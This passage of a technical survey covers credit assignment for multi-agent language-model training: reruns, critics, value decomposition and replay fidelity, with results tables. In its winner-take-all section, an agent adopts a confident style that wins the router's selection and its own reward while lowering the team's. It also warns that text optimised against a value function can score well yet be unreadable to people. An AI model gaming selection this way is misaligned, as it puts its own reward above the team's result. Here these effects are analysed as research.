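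To see how these combine, they split each message's four continuations into two pairs, ranked the messages by each pair, and correlated the two rankings. This correlation, called split-half reliability, is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. In the table, signal is the variance of the messages' true values, and noise is the variance of an average over four continuations.

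| Workflow | Decision points | Signal | Noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

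Lengthening the chain from two agents to ten roughly doubles the noise and shrinks the signal about 25-fold. To match the two-agent chain's signal-to-noise ratio, the ten-agent chain would need more than 50 times as many continuations, or roughly 200 per message instead of 4.

Workflow length only partly explains the differences in reliability. The two agents that alternate for four turns have a higher reliability than the three-agent chain, although their workflow has more decision points. All the figures are for the first message in the workflow, which in the ten-agent chain comes from a Reader that only restates the problem. If nearly all restatements are equally useful, the right update for the Reader is close to zero. C3's estimates would then mostly add noise, and skipping that role would avoid that noise and save computation. The later roles may have more to learn, but the experiment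 did not measure their reliability.

### Reruns compared with a trained critic

A critic that could predict a message's value from its text would make the continuations unnecessary. Chen and colleagues trained one on C3's data from the two-agent team, which covered 400 problems with four plans per problem and four answers per plan. On held-out problems, they compared each method's ranking of four plans with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations per plan. C3's rankings, based on four continuations per plan, had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for the critic's. Two independent reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest score the test could measure.

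The comparison favours C3 in one respect, since C3 runs 16 continuations on each test problem and the critic runs none. The critic was also a small text encoder, and a larger one might rank plans better. The gap remained with two and four times as many training runs, where the critic's 95% confidence interval never went above 0.45 and C3's began at 0.59. VinePPO's tests suggest that size alone may not help either, because a value network for a 7-billion-parameter model had the same trouble ranking steps.

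The continuations also provide a check on removal. For 150 problems, Chen and colleagues replaced the first message in the three-agent chain with an empty one and compared the success rate with the average for that role's real messages. On the 52 problems where the message strongly affected the final answer and the sampled messages differed in estimated value, the difference averaged only +0.02, but its typical absolute size on individual problems was 0.20. Part of that 0.20 is sampling noise, since each estimate comes from few runs, but the results are consistent with help on some problems largely cancelling harm on others.

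### Results in training

Chen and colleagues trained the two-agent team with C3, with MAGRPO's shared reward, and with MAPPO, whose critic estimates a baseline for each decision point. They allowed every method eight final answers per problem. The main experiment limited each message to 512 tokens and repeated training with five random seeds. A second experiment allowed 2,048 tokens per message and trained one team per method. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

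| Benchmark | Token limit | Untrained | MAPPO | MAGRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 512 | – | 69.3 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 512 | – | 3.3 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| MATH500 | 2,048 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| Minerva-Math | 2,048 | 59.2 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| AMC23 | 2,048 | 75.8 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 2,048 | 28.6 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 30.6 |

C3 scored 8.3 points higher than MAGRPO on MATH500 at 512 tokens (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 9.1), and the lead was consistent across seeds. This is the only clear difference in the main experiment. AIME 2025 has just 30 problems, and all three methods scored within about a point of each other on the two easier benchmarks, CMATH and GSM8K.

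The short limit probably accounts for much of the lead. The untrained team scored 88.5% on MATH500 with 2,048 tokens, more than any of the teams trained and tested with 512. The main experiment may therefore mostly measure how well each method teaches a team to fit its work into 512 tokens. Under the longer limit, C3 beat the untrained team by one point on MATH500 and by 2.3 points on average over the four benchmarks, and more than half of the average gain came from AMC23's 40 problems. MAGRPO's training collapsed under the longer limit. The table shows its scores at step 250, before the collapse, and its final model solved only 1.9% of MATH500.

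Other differences make it hard to credit the whole improvement to better advantages. MAPPO's implementation divided each message's advantage by the number of tokens in the message, and C3's did not. C3 also trained on two plans and eight answers per problem, while the other methods used eight of each. In a three-agent chain trained with the 512-token limit, C3 again led on MATH500 and on the average of MATH500, CMATH and GSM8K. Chen and colleagues did not train the longer workflows, where the first role's estimates were least reliable.

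### The cost of continuing every message

The cost depends on how many roles remain after each decision point. In a chain of K roles, the trainer writes n new messages at every decision point, and each continuation adds one message for every later role. Leaving out the original run that supplies the contexts, the total is

n · K + n · c · K(K − 1)/2 messages.

With four alternatives at each decision point and four continuations of each alternative, a two-role chain takes 20 messages for the planner and 4 for the executor, whose answers need no continuation. The total of 24 messages equals 12 ordinary runs. A five-role chain takes 180 messages, or 36 ordinary runs. A ten-role chain takes 760 messages (40 alternatives and 720 later messages), or 76 ordinary runs.

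C3's training used a much smaller tree, with two plans and four answers to each. This takes 10 messages, whereas eight separate runs take 16. C3 therefore used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO with the 2,048-token limit (120 million against 192 million), even though it ran every alternative to the end.

The smaller tree tries only two plans per problem instead of eight, which is a drawback for the planner. The measured variances of the two-agent chain, S = 0.077 for the differences between plans and σ² = 0.092 for the outcome after a given plan, allow a rough estimate of the effect. If the size of ∇log π is unrelated to the reward, the noise in a role's average update on one problem is proportional to the following quantities, with leave-one-out baselines throughout.

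| Role | 2-by-4 tree | Eight separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | S + σ²/4 = 0.100 | (S + σ²)/7 = 0.024 |
| Executor | σ²/6 = 0.015 | (S + σ²)/7 = 0.024 |

The tree makes the planner's update about four times as noisy and the executor's over a third less noisy. Averaging four answers gives a better estimate of each plan, but it does not make up for trying so few plans. C3's improvement in training may therefore come more from the executor, which also wrote eight of every ten messages in the training data. Running the same tree with the plain team reward for both roles would be a useful test.

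Trainers can also save by rerunning only some decisions. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, do this for a single agent that searches for evidence and answers questions. A predictor gives every action a provisional credit d. With a known probability q, the trainer then restores the state, runs both the original action and an alternative to the end, and records the difference D between their scores. The final credit is

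d + (D − d)/q if the trainer reran the action, and d if it did not.

Suppose the predictor gives an action a credit of 0.3, its true credit is 0.1, and the trainer reruns a quarter of such actions (q = 1/4). D averages 0.1, so the correction to a rerun action averages 4 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.8. Only a quarter of the actions are rerun, so the correction averages −0.2 over all of them, which removes the bias. Single corrections can still be very large. If D is 1, the action's credit is 0.3 + 4 × (1 − 0.3) = 3.1. The random variation in D also contributes 1/q times as much variance as it would if the trainer reran every action, and a better predictor does not reduce that part.

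With this method, the agent answered correctly with complete evidence on 56.7% of HotpotQA questions and 36.8% of MuSiQue questions. These rates were 4.2 and 3.9 percentage points higher than those of a comparison method that made the same number of reruns without the correction. In a team, the same approach could concentrate reruns on roles whose messages affect the result, but Meng and colleagues tested only a single agent.

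Giving the compared runs the same random draws also reduces the number of runs needed. If the executor's draws are independent in the two runs, the difference between one result with a good plan and one with a bad plan has a variance of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. Suppose instead that a single random number between 0 and 1 decides both runs, and the executor succeeds when it is below 0.8 with the good plan and below 0.4 with the bad one. The average difference is still 0.4, but its variance falls to 0.24. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies this technique to language-model agents whose tools are deterministic or return cached results. Its benefit for written messages will depend on how similar the two continuations remain, because the same random number can select quite different words once the contexts differ.

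### When a rerun is not a true rerun

All these methods assume that the trainer can return to the same situation. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the trace records everything that affects the later roles, including tool results, memory and decisions about who acts next, the rerun is faithful. If something is random, such as a tool that returns a random sample of documents, the trainer can redraw it from the same distribution, which adds noise but no bias. Anything relevant that is neither recorded nor redrawn is hidden state, and it may bias the estimate. For example, an executor might save notes in a file outside the trace. If the first continuation leaves a useful note there, later continuations can read it, and they will make the plan look better than it is.

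Software agents act on files as well as text, so restoring their messages is not enough. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) rebuilt the files by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the computing environment. In 707 of 708 reruns, every command returned the same success or error code as before. This suggests that this kind of environment is fairly easy to restore, although matching codes don't prove that every file was identical. The same procedure would be unsafe with a live service, because rerunning a command that sent an email would send it again, and a website may have changed since the first run.

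Gonuguntla studied how to evaluate systems that switch models partway through a task. Some evaluations reuse text from an old run as if the switch would not have affected it. When another model took over 30% of the way through, at most 8% of the recorded later steps still matched what happened. Replacing a whole model changes more than replacing one message, so this figure probably overstates the problem for credit assignment, but it still supports regenerating every later message that could have depended on the replaced one.

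Even the same model often continued differently from a restored state. Gonuguntla set the models to choose the most probable token every time, yet one that ran with 8-bit numbers diverged from its original commands in more than 90% of reruns. A second model, compressed differently, diverged in about half. Divergence alone isn't a problem for C3, which samples different continuations on purpose and only requires their probabilities to be right. But a trainer can't test whether a restoration worked by checking that the model produces the same text.

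The cause can be rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Adding rounded numbers in a different order gives slightly different results, and the order depends on which other requests the hardware is processing and on whether the model is reading text or writing it. A model that rereads its own half-finished text can therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the next token than it did the first time. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how much this affects the credit given to single tokens. It used maths problems and positions where the model's two most probable tokens were nearly tied. The credit was the success rate after the token the model chose minus the success rate after the other one.

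Each credit was positive, negative or zero. When Matteson resumed twice from the model's saved internal state, with the same random seeds, 9% to 23% of the credits changed category. When the model reread the text instead, 34% to 49% did. Most of these credits moved to or from zero, and at most about 6% switched between positive and negative. The average change was −0.011, small enough to be due to chance, so rereading seems to add noise rather than bias. C3 averages over continuations and problems, which should cancel most of this noise. The noise affects methods that label messages using a cut-off, such as MALT, more strongly, because a small change near the cut-off can flip a message's label.

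The differences vanished when Matteson used software that performs the arithmetic in the same order whatever else the hardware is processing, and all 395 credits tested were identical. Matteson also develops a tool for saving a model's internal state, but recommends the fixed-order software first. The experiments covered only single tokens and one set of school maths problems. Replacing a whole message usually changes the context much more than swapping one nearly tied token, so rounding differences may matter less for teams.

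Averaging over reruns can't correct an error that always shifts the reward in the same direction. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which reruns software agents from copies of their environment, tested imperfect restoration by replacing some tool outputs with outputs from other runs. Performance declined gradually, and averaging two reruns instead of using one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. But these added errors were roughly symmetric, whereas a restored environment that is always missing a file would lower the success rate however many times the trainer ran it. The trainer can detect such an error by also rerunning the original messages, whose average reward over many problems should match that of the original runs.

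## Can value decomposition handle actions made of text?

QMIX needs a list of each agent's possible actions because it searches them at two points. When an agent acts, it looks for its highest-scoring action. During training, QMIX looks for the agents' best next actions to calculate the learning target, which is the reward plus the highest value the team could reach from the next step. Neither search is possible over all the messages an agent could write.

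*Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) lists QTRAN and attention-based mixing among the successors to QMIX. These methods can represent more kinds of team value function than QMIX can, but each agent still has to find its best action among all the texts it could write.

Treating each token as an action limits the possible actions to the vocabulary, which a language model already scores in one pass. But a 200-token plan then becomes 200 decisions, and the only reward arrives after the executor has finished. *MARFT* (Liao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) considers values hard to learn for whole messages, because there are too many of them, and for single tokens, because their rewards are too sparse. It also warns that text chosen to maximise a value function can earn high rewards and still be incomprehensible to people.

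One response is to apply QMIX only to choices that fit on a list. Another is to let the language model choose the words and use decomposition only to estimate how much credit to give each message.

### Choosing who talks to whom

*Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies QMIX to the links between agents. In each round of discussion, every agent picks one of six actions, and the choices together determine who reads whose messages.

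| Action | Effect on the links |
|---|---|
| Work alone | The agent sends its message to nobody |
| Broadcast | It sends its message to every other agent |
| Query | It sends its message to one chosen agent |
| Collect | It receives messages from every other agent |
| Verify | It passes its output to the next agent for checking |
| Debate | It exchanges messages with one partner |

A team has three agents, so there are only 216 combinations per round. A final step combines the agents' outputs into one answer after two rounds for coding and reasoning tasks, or three for maths.

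Training adjusts a small network, which encodes the current links, stores information from earlier rounds and scores the six actions, and the mixing network, which combines the three agents' scores. The reward is a weighted accuracy score minus a penalty for the tokens used. The language models that write the messages, GPT-OSS 120B or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, keep their original weights, so the method can learn when a planner should send its plan but not how to write a better one.

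Trained on 15 problems in each of three domains, Agent Q-Mix averaged 72.7% over seven benchmarks with GPT-OSS. AutoGen, the best of the other multi-agent systems, averaged 68.6%, and GPT-OSS alone averaged 48.7%. With Gemini, Agent Q-Mix averaged 66.9% and the best alternative averaged 64.9%. On 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Agent Q-Mix answered four more correctly than the next-best systems. On the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions with GPT-OSS, it used 112,000 tokens, while most other multi-agent systems used between 471,000 and 2.71 million.

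Much of the lead over AutoGen comes from a small number of problems. Three of the benchmarks have 30 problems each, and the largest gap, on MMLU-Pro, is eight questions out of 70. The 15 reasoning questions used in training come from the same validation split as those 70. The comparison is also between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much monotonic mixing contributed.

QMIX still requires each agent to rank its actions the same way for these choices, whatever the others do in that round. Suppose two agents know a fact that a third one needs. The team gets a reward of 1 if exactly one of them broadcasts it, 0.9 if both do, because of the extra tokens, and 0 if neither does. Broadcasting is the better choice for one agent only if the other stays silent, so monotonic mixing can't fit these rewards exactly. If all four outcomes are weighted equally, the closest fit assigns 0.97 to each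 of the three outcomes with a broadcast. Agents that follow it might both broadcast, but that lowers the team's reward by only 0.1. The restriction does much less harm here than in the format-matching task, where a wrong combination earned nothing.

*Traceable Latent Variable Discovery Based on Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) places a mixing network over the belief states of several language models. It also gives each model hand-designed local rewards for things such as its confidence and the quality of its contribution, so only part of the credit comes from the decomposition.

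### Fitting the team reward as a sum

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, train the language models themselves and decompose the reward only to calculate each role's advantage. The trainer first sorts each role's messages into a few categories, such as the option a message picks in a multiple-choice question. It then models the reward of a run as a sum with one term per role, where a_k is the category of role k's message:

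R ≈ φ_1(a_1) + φ_2(a_2) + … + φ_K(a_K).

The trainer finds the values φ by ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty on large coefficients:

φ = (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹ Ψᵀr.

Each row of Ψ describes one run, with a 1 for every category that occurred in it and a 0 for the rest. The vector r lists the rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If role k has read the context h, its estimated advantage is

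When the team's value is a sum of one term φ per role, the advantage of role k's action a_k in context h is A_k = φ_k(a_k) − E(φ_k | h) + Σ [ E(φ_j | h, a_k) − E(φ_j | h) ], where the sum runs over the later roles j. The first difference measures how the action changes role k's own term relative to its expected value, and the sum measures how the action changes the expected terms of the later roles.

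The first two terms are the direct effect of the message. The sum is its indirect effect, or how much the message changes what the later roles contribute. Earlier roles don't appear because role k can't change what it has already read.

The indirect effect makes a sum less restrictive in a chain than in a team that acts simultaneously. In the original planner–executor team, the executor succeeds 80% of the time after a good plan and 40% after a bad one. If the executor's categories are "right" and "wrong", the reward depends only on the answer, so a sum fits it exactly with φ = 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. The planner's direct effect is then zero, but a good plan raises the executor's expected value from 0.6 to 0.8, and a bad one lowers it to 0.4. The planner therefore gets its true advantages, +0.2 for a good plan and −0.2 for a bad one.

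So when the grader scores only the last message, a sum is enough as long as the categories for that message separate good outputs from bad ones, which categories of free text may not do. If all the executor's answers fell into one category, the planner would still get +0.2 and −0.2, now as a direct effect, but the executor would get zero for every answer and learn nothing.

#### What COSAC assumes and what it saves

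COSAC assumes that the roles act in a fixed order, that each acts once and sees what the earlier roles did, and that one reward arrives at the end. It updates the roles one at a time in the same order. When the trainer updates the executor, the planner has changed but the executor has not, so the executor's advantage after each recorded plan is still correct, although the new planner might write those plans less often. HA-GRPO, one of the comparison methods, instead weights each run by the product of the ratios of new to old probabilities for every role already updated. In long chains, this product varies so much that the correction becomes very noisy.

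To estimate the expected values in the formula, the trainer has the later roles write new messages, once after the role's actual message and once after a redrawn one. It sorts these messages into categories and looks up their coefficients instead of grading the new outputs. However, one such pair for every role in a four-role chain requires 16 extra messages, four times as many as the run itself. COSAC therefore saves most when grading takes a lot of computation, for example with a large judge model, and little when a program can check a maths answer instantly.

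When the fitted reward replaces the actual one, errors in the fit can bias the update. Deshmukh and colleagues bound this bias by the sum of two quantities: how much the fitting error changes with the role's own action, and the largest fitting error multiplied by how strongly that action changes the later roles' behaviour.

In a version of the format task, this bias keeps the executor from ever learning to match the planner's format. Suppose the executor can now read whether the planner chose JSON or plain text, and the team succeeds if the executor uses the same format. While both still choose at random, each format succeeds half the time for each role, so the additive fit gives every choice zero credit. Shared reward would instead give +0.5 to every match and −0.5 to every mismatch.

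Deshmukh and colleagues tested a game of this kind, in which two agents each choose one of four numbered actions and win if both numbers are odd or both are even. Regret, the reward lost during learning, was 0.144 for the additive version of COSAC, worse than the 0.104 for shared reward. Adding a coefficient for every pair of actions lowered COSAC's regret to 0.084, but the number of pair coefficients grows quickly. Four roles with ten categories each need 40 single coefficients and 600 pair coefficients.

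#### Tests in simulation and with language models

In a larger simulation, each agent had four actions, and rewards ranged from purely additive to strongly interacting. The table gives the average regret without pair terms.

| Number of agents | Shared reward | COSAC | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.255 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.273 |

COSAC's advantage appears only in larger teams, where more roles add noise to the shared reward. C3 did poorly largely because the budget limited the number of graded outcomes. C3 grades every continuation, so it could make fewer updates, while COSAC's continuations didn't count towards the limit.

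In the first language-model experiment, four copies of Qwen3-0.6B took turns answering each of ten science questions, with each copy reading the earlier agents' reasoning. The categories were the answer options. When the team was rewarded only for agreeing on the correct answer, the average reward over training was 0.721 with COSAC, 0.663 with shared reward and 0.564 with C3. When the reward depended on each agent's own correctness, the averages for COSAC and shared reward were closer, at 0.757 and 0.738, and shared reward was slightly higher at the end of training. These figures measure how fast the teams learned ten selected questions, not how well they would answer new ones.

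The second experiment tests COSAC on free text. A planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer, each a Qwen3-1.7B model with its own trained weights, wrote short Python programs. COSAC grouped their messages by embedding similarity and included pair terms. Over ten tasks, its average reward during training was 0.948, compared with 0.867 for shared reward.

One task accounted for 81% of that gain. COSAC won on four tasks, tied on two and lost on four, and the overall difference was borderline (p = 0.051). COSAC used four times its default learning rate to compensate for its smaller advantages. Deshmukh and colleagues tuned neither method for these tasks. The experiment shows that COSAC can run on free text, but it is weak evidence that text categories assign credit better than shared reward does.

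### One critic for the whole team

A critic that reads the messages needs no categories. Liao and colleagues build MARFT on a different decomposition, which splits the advantage of a whole run among the roles in the order in which they act:

A(plan, answer) = A(plan) + A(answer | plan).

When the executor gets the right answer despite a bad plan, for example, the planner's advantage is −0.2 and the executor's is +0.6. Their sum, +0.4, is how far the run beat the team's average. This identity holds however strongly the roles interact, because the executor's advantage depends on the plan.

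MARFT uses one central critic for all roles. A language model reads the trace so far, and a trained output layer turns its internal representation into V, a prediction of the team's final reward. Generalised advantage estimation then combines the changes in V with the reward. If each message counts as one step and x is the problem, the advantages are

planner: V(x, plan) − V(x) + w · [ R − V(x, plan) ],

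executor: R − V(x, plan).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 1, the planner's signal reduces to R − V(x), which is shared reward with a learned baseline. At w = 0, the signal depends entirely on the critic's estimate of the plan's value, which removes the noise from the executor but introduces any error in the critic.

MARFT's token-level version applies this calculation from one token to the next, so every token gets its own advantage. In the message-level version, the published objective uses a single advantage for the whole team in each turn, so the critic doesn't separate the planner's credit from the executor's.

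Liao and colleagues compared MARFT with independent PPO, in which each role has its own critic. They trained teams of two to four roles, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for maths and a 3-billion one for coding. MARFT scored higher in all 24 combinations of benchmark and team size, whether or not the roles shared weights. With two roles that shared weights, MARFT's accuracy on MATH500 was 52.0%, compared with 49.5% for independent PPO. With four, it was 50.6%, compared with 49.8%.

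Those 24 results come from only six trained teams per method, each tested on several benchmarks, and Liao and colleagues do not report the spread across training runs. It is also unclear how much the central critic contributed. In a planner–executor chain, the executor already receives the problem and the plan, so its own critic could receive the same information as a central one. Any benefit from centralising may come from training one critic on both roles' data.

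#### Agents that work in parallel

A central critic can help more when agents can't read each other's work. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that respond in parallel over several turns, each seeing only its own history. Its CoLLM-CC method uses one critic that reads all the histories, while CoLLM-DC gives each agent a critic that reads only that agent's history. The paper compares both with MAGRPO, which uses a shared reward without a critic.

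The three methods performed about equally on writing tasks with frequent rewards. CoLLM-CC did best on coding tasks with sparse rewards and on long tasks in the video game Minecraft, where MAGRPO needed many more samples and CoLLM-DC failed to converge. A critic cannot easily predict outcomes from one agent's history, because the same history can lead to different outcomes as the other agents' behaviour changes.

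Sampling can replace the critic, but the number of messages the agents must generate rises steeply with the number of turns. If two agents try four joint responses at every turn and continue from each one, the full tree over four turns takes 680 messages, compared with eight for a single run with a critic.

However, CoLLM-CC doesn't identify which agent deserves the credit. Its advantage for turn t is

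A_t = r_t + γ · V(h_(t+1)) − V(h_t),

where r_t is the team's reward for that turn, h_t contains all the agents' histories and γ discounts later rewards. Every agent's message in the turn gets the same A_t. The critic helps to find the turn that mattered, but within that turn the method is still shared reward.

Learning such a critic from text is also hard, as the poor plan rankings of the critic tested against C3 suggest. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) identify long histories as a main limit on CoLLM-CC, because the critic must infer the state of the task from them. Their method, BCMAAC, gives each agent a small recurrent network that summarises structured information about the task. During training, the network also learns to predict the partner's actions and facts the agent can't see. The critic then takes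 these summaries as input instead of the full text.

Chen, Liu and Amato report better results than an ordinary central critic in Minecraft, web search and tool use, especially over many turns. The extra training needs labels from the environment's internal state, which are available in a game but usually not in a maths problem. Every agent still receives the same advantage.

*LangMARL* (2026) assigns credit to each agent separately. Its central critic reads the whole run and writes an assessment of each agent. Another component then uses that assessment to revise the agent's policy, which is also written in words. This avoids learning a numerical value, but it doesn't produce an advantage estimate that a policy gradient could use.

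### When one number per agent is enough

COSAC's additive version assigns a fixed value to each role's action, while MARFT's decomposition lets a role's credit depend on what came before. Ben-Gal and Tong prove a result that shows what fixed values can't do. Let v(S) be the value of a group of agents S, with v = 0 for an empty group. They ask whether each agent can have one number Δ_i, the same in every group, so that

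v(S) = Σ Δ_i, summed over the agents i in S,

for every possible group. Their Proposition 2 states that such numbers exist only if the agents never interact, meaning that adding one agent to a group always changes its value by the same amount whether or not another agent is present.

The planner and executor from the discussion of removal show why. The planner alone scores 0, the executor alone scores 0.3, and together they score 0.8. To match the scores of the one-member groups, the planner's number must be 0 and the executor's must be 0.3. These add up to 0.3, which leaves out the 0.5 that the team gains only when the executor has a plan to work from. Raising either number would fix the total but give the wrong value for that agent alone.

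Ben-Gal and Tong solve this by letting an agent's contribution depend on which agents are already present, as in the joining orders used to define the Shapley value. They prove that the amounts each agent adds on joining are the only contributions that add up to the group's value in every order. MARFT's identity has the same structure, but it uses only the order in which the roles write, and it credits messages instead of the agents' presence.

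Ben-Gal and Tong point out that the proposition limits how numbers can represent the value of groups, but not which signals can train the agents. For example, when the planner and executor chose simultaneously, an additive fit missed their interaction but still gave each role the right average credit. The additive fit failed in the odd-and-even game because an executor that reads the plan needs different credit for the same action after different plans.

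Even there, an additive model can serve as a baseline. The trainer subtracts the model's prediction, based only on what the role has read, from the actual reward. If the model was fitted to other runs, the average update is correct by the baseline rule, even when the prediction is poor. In the format task, the prediction is always 0.5, so matching the plan earns +0.5 and the executor can learn.

How much noise this removes depends on the role's position. In the original planner–executor team, a baseline conditioned on whether the plan is good lowers the variance of the executor's signal from 0.24 to 0.20. It doesn't reduce the variance of the planner's signal, because the planner writes first. Replacing the reward with the plan's true success rate would cut that variance from 0.24 to 0.04. COSAC and critics with w below 1 are meant to achieve this larger reduction, but the planner then also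 learns from the model's errors.

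## When does individual credit learn faster than shared reward?

Every gradient-correct signal gives a role the same average update as shared reward, so it can speed up learning only by making individual updates less noisy. Ben-Gal and Tong measured how much noise several signals remove and whether that improves training. In their teams, agents compete instead of taking turns. Several agents answer the same problem without seeing each other's work, and a router picks one answer to submit. The grader scores only that answer.

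In most of the experiments, the router rates every answer and turns the ratings into probabilities, so it is more likely to send out a better-rated answer. A small share of the time, it instead picks an answer uniformly at random, which keeps every answer's probability above zero.

### Paying only the selected agent

Ben-Gal and Tong use "winner-take-all" for the rule that rewards only the agent whose answer the team outputs. In their two-agent example, the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8, and the values in the table are averages over the router's choice. Agent 1's removal contribution is the team's average reward minus the reward the team would get with agent 2 alone.

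| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team reward | Winner-take-all pay to agent 1 | Agent 1's removal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| wrong | right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Winner-take-all rewards agent 1 for successes that agent 2 would have achieved anyway, and doesn't penalize it for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. This doesn't yet distort training. Whatever agent 2 does, a right answer from agent 1 gets 0.8 more reward than a wrong one in all three columns, so all three signals train agent 1 in the same way.

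The distortion arises when agent 1 can change its own chance of selection. Suppose it can write in a plain or confident style, the router selects confident answers more often, and agent 2 is right 80% of the time.

| Agent 1's style | Chance of selection | Chance of being right | Agent 1's pay | Agent 2's pay | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| confident | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

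The confident style raises agent 1's individual reward by 0.13 but lowers the team's reward by 0.11, because agent 2's reward falls by 0.24. Removal credit correctly favors the plain style. Agent 2 alone would get a reward of 0.8, so agent 1's contribution is −0.05 in the plain style and −0.16 in the confident one.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this holds in general. Let U_i be agent i's expected pay. Some agent receives every reward, so the team's expected reward J is the sum of all the U's. The average winner-take-all update for agent i is the gradient of U_i, and its bias is therefore

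∇U_i − ∇J = −∇ Σ U_j, summed over the other agents j,

where every gradient is with respect to agent i's parameters. The bias disappears if the router looks only at the problem, because then nothing agent i writes can take selections from the others. If the router's ratings rise with the answers' true scores, winner-take-all still pushes an agent towards better answers, but too hard.

The paper's abstract misleadingly attributes this fault to "standard shared-reward training". The theorem is about winner-take-all, and the paper itself lists shared reward as a gradient-correct signal.

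Ben-Gal and Tong also warn that winner-take-all can favour risky answers over safe ones. In their example, agent 1 chooses between an answer that always scores 0.5 and one that is equally likely to score 0 or 1, and the router rates answers by their true scores. The gamble gives agent 1 a higher expected reward, but it can also help the team. If agent 2 always scores 0.5, the gamble raises agent 1's expected reward and the team's by the same 0.061, because the router tends to choose agent 1's answer when the gamble succeeds and agent 2's when it fails.

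The bias hurt performance in eight small simulated teams whose gradients Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate exactly. Shared reward achieved 99% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 85% for winner-take-all, which did worse in all eight teams. They predicted that the bias would be measurable late in the training of their language-model teams, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish it from zero.

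### The three parts of the noise

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that you can't tell who contributed from the distribution of team rewards. If two agents are each right half the time, a team that always submits agent 1's answer has the same success rate as a team that always submits agent 2's, although agent 1 determines everything in the first team and nothing in the second. Shared reward can still train agent 1 correctly because it links each reward to the message that agent 1 wrote in that run. If agent 1's message has no effect, its updates average to zero, but each one still adds noise.

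To measure it, write an agent's signal as

X = r̄ − β + ζ.

Here r̄ is the average team reward given everyone's answers, β is a baseline that depends only on the problem and the other agents' answers, and ζ is a random error that averages zero once all the answers are fixed. Let w be the squared length of ∇log π, and w̄ its average for the problem. The variance of the update, added up over the agent's parameters, is

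Var( X · ∇log π ) = V_min + E[ w̄ · (B* − β)² ] + E[ w · ζ² ].

V_min is the variance that remains with the best possible baseline and no random error. The next term measures how far the chosen baseline is from the best one, B*. B* is the average team reward given the other agents' answers, with more weight on messages that have large gradients. The last term is the signal's random error. For shared reward with nothing subtracted, β is 0 and ζ is the random error from the router's draw.

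The choice of baseline does not affect V_min. An older decomposition, in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021), splits the variance into parts due to the state, the other agents' actions and the agent's own action. The paper shows that a baseline changes only the last part.

A small example shows how the other two terms trade off. Suppose both agents are right half the time, the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8 regardless of their answers, and a single log-odds parameter controls each agent's probability of answering correctly. V_min is then zero. The table gives the sum of the baseline error and the random error.

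| Signal | For agent 1 | For agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0.065 + 0.020 = 0.085 | 0.1025 + 0.020 = 0.1225 |
| Team reward minus its average | 0.0025 + 0.020 = 0.0225 | 0.040 + 0.020 = 0.060 |
| Exact removal contribution | 0.040 + 0 = 0.040 | 0.0025 + 0 = 0.0025 |

For agent 2, removal credit is 24 times less noisy than shared reward with its usual baseline, but for agent 1 it is nearly twice as noisy. This is because removal credit uses each agent's score as the other's baseline, and agent 1's score is an excellent predictor of the team's usual reward while agent 2's is a poor one. Removal credit helps most with agents whose answers the team seldom submits.

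Less noise matters because it permits larger steps. If L limits how fast the gradient of J can change as the parameters move, a step of size η along an unbiased update u raises J on average as long as

η < 2 · ‖∇J‖² / ( L · E‖u‖² ).

Halving the average squared update therefore doubles the largest step that is sure to help.

### Removal credit from the training log

Li and colleagues reran the solver alone to get removal credit, but a routed team needs no reruns. The agents never read each other's answers, so removing one leaves the other texts as they were, and the trainer only has to apply the router's rule to the answers that remain. Let p_j be the probability that the router picks answer j, q_j the probability after agent i's removal, and r_j the answer's expected score. Agent i's removal contribution is

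Δ_i = Σ p_j · r_j − Σ q_j · r_j,

where the second sum leaves out agent i. The trainer knows every probability but only one grade, that of the submitted answer.

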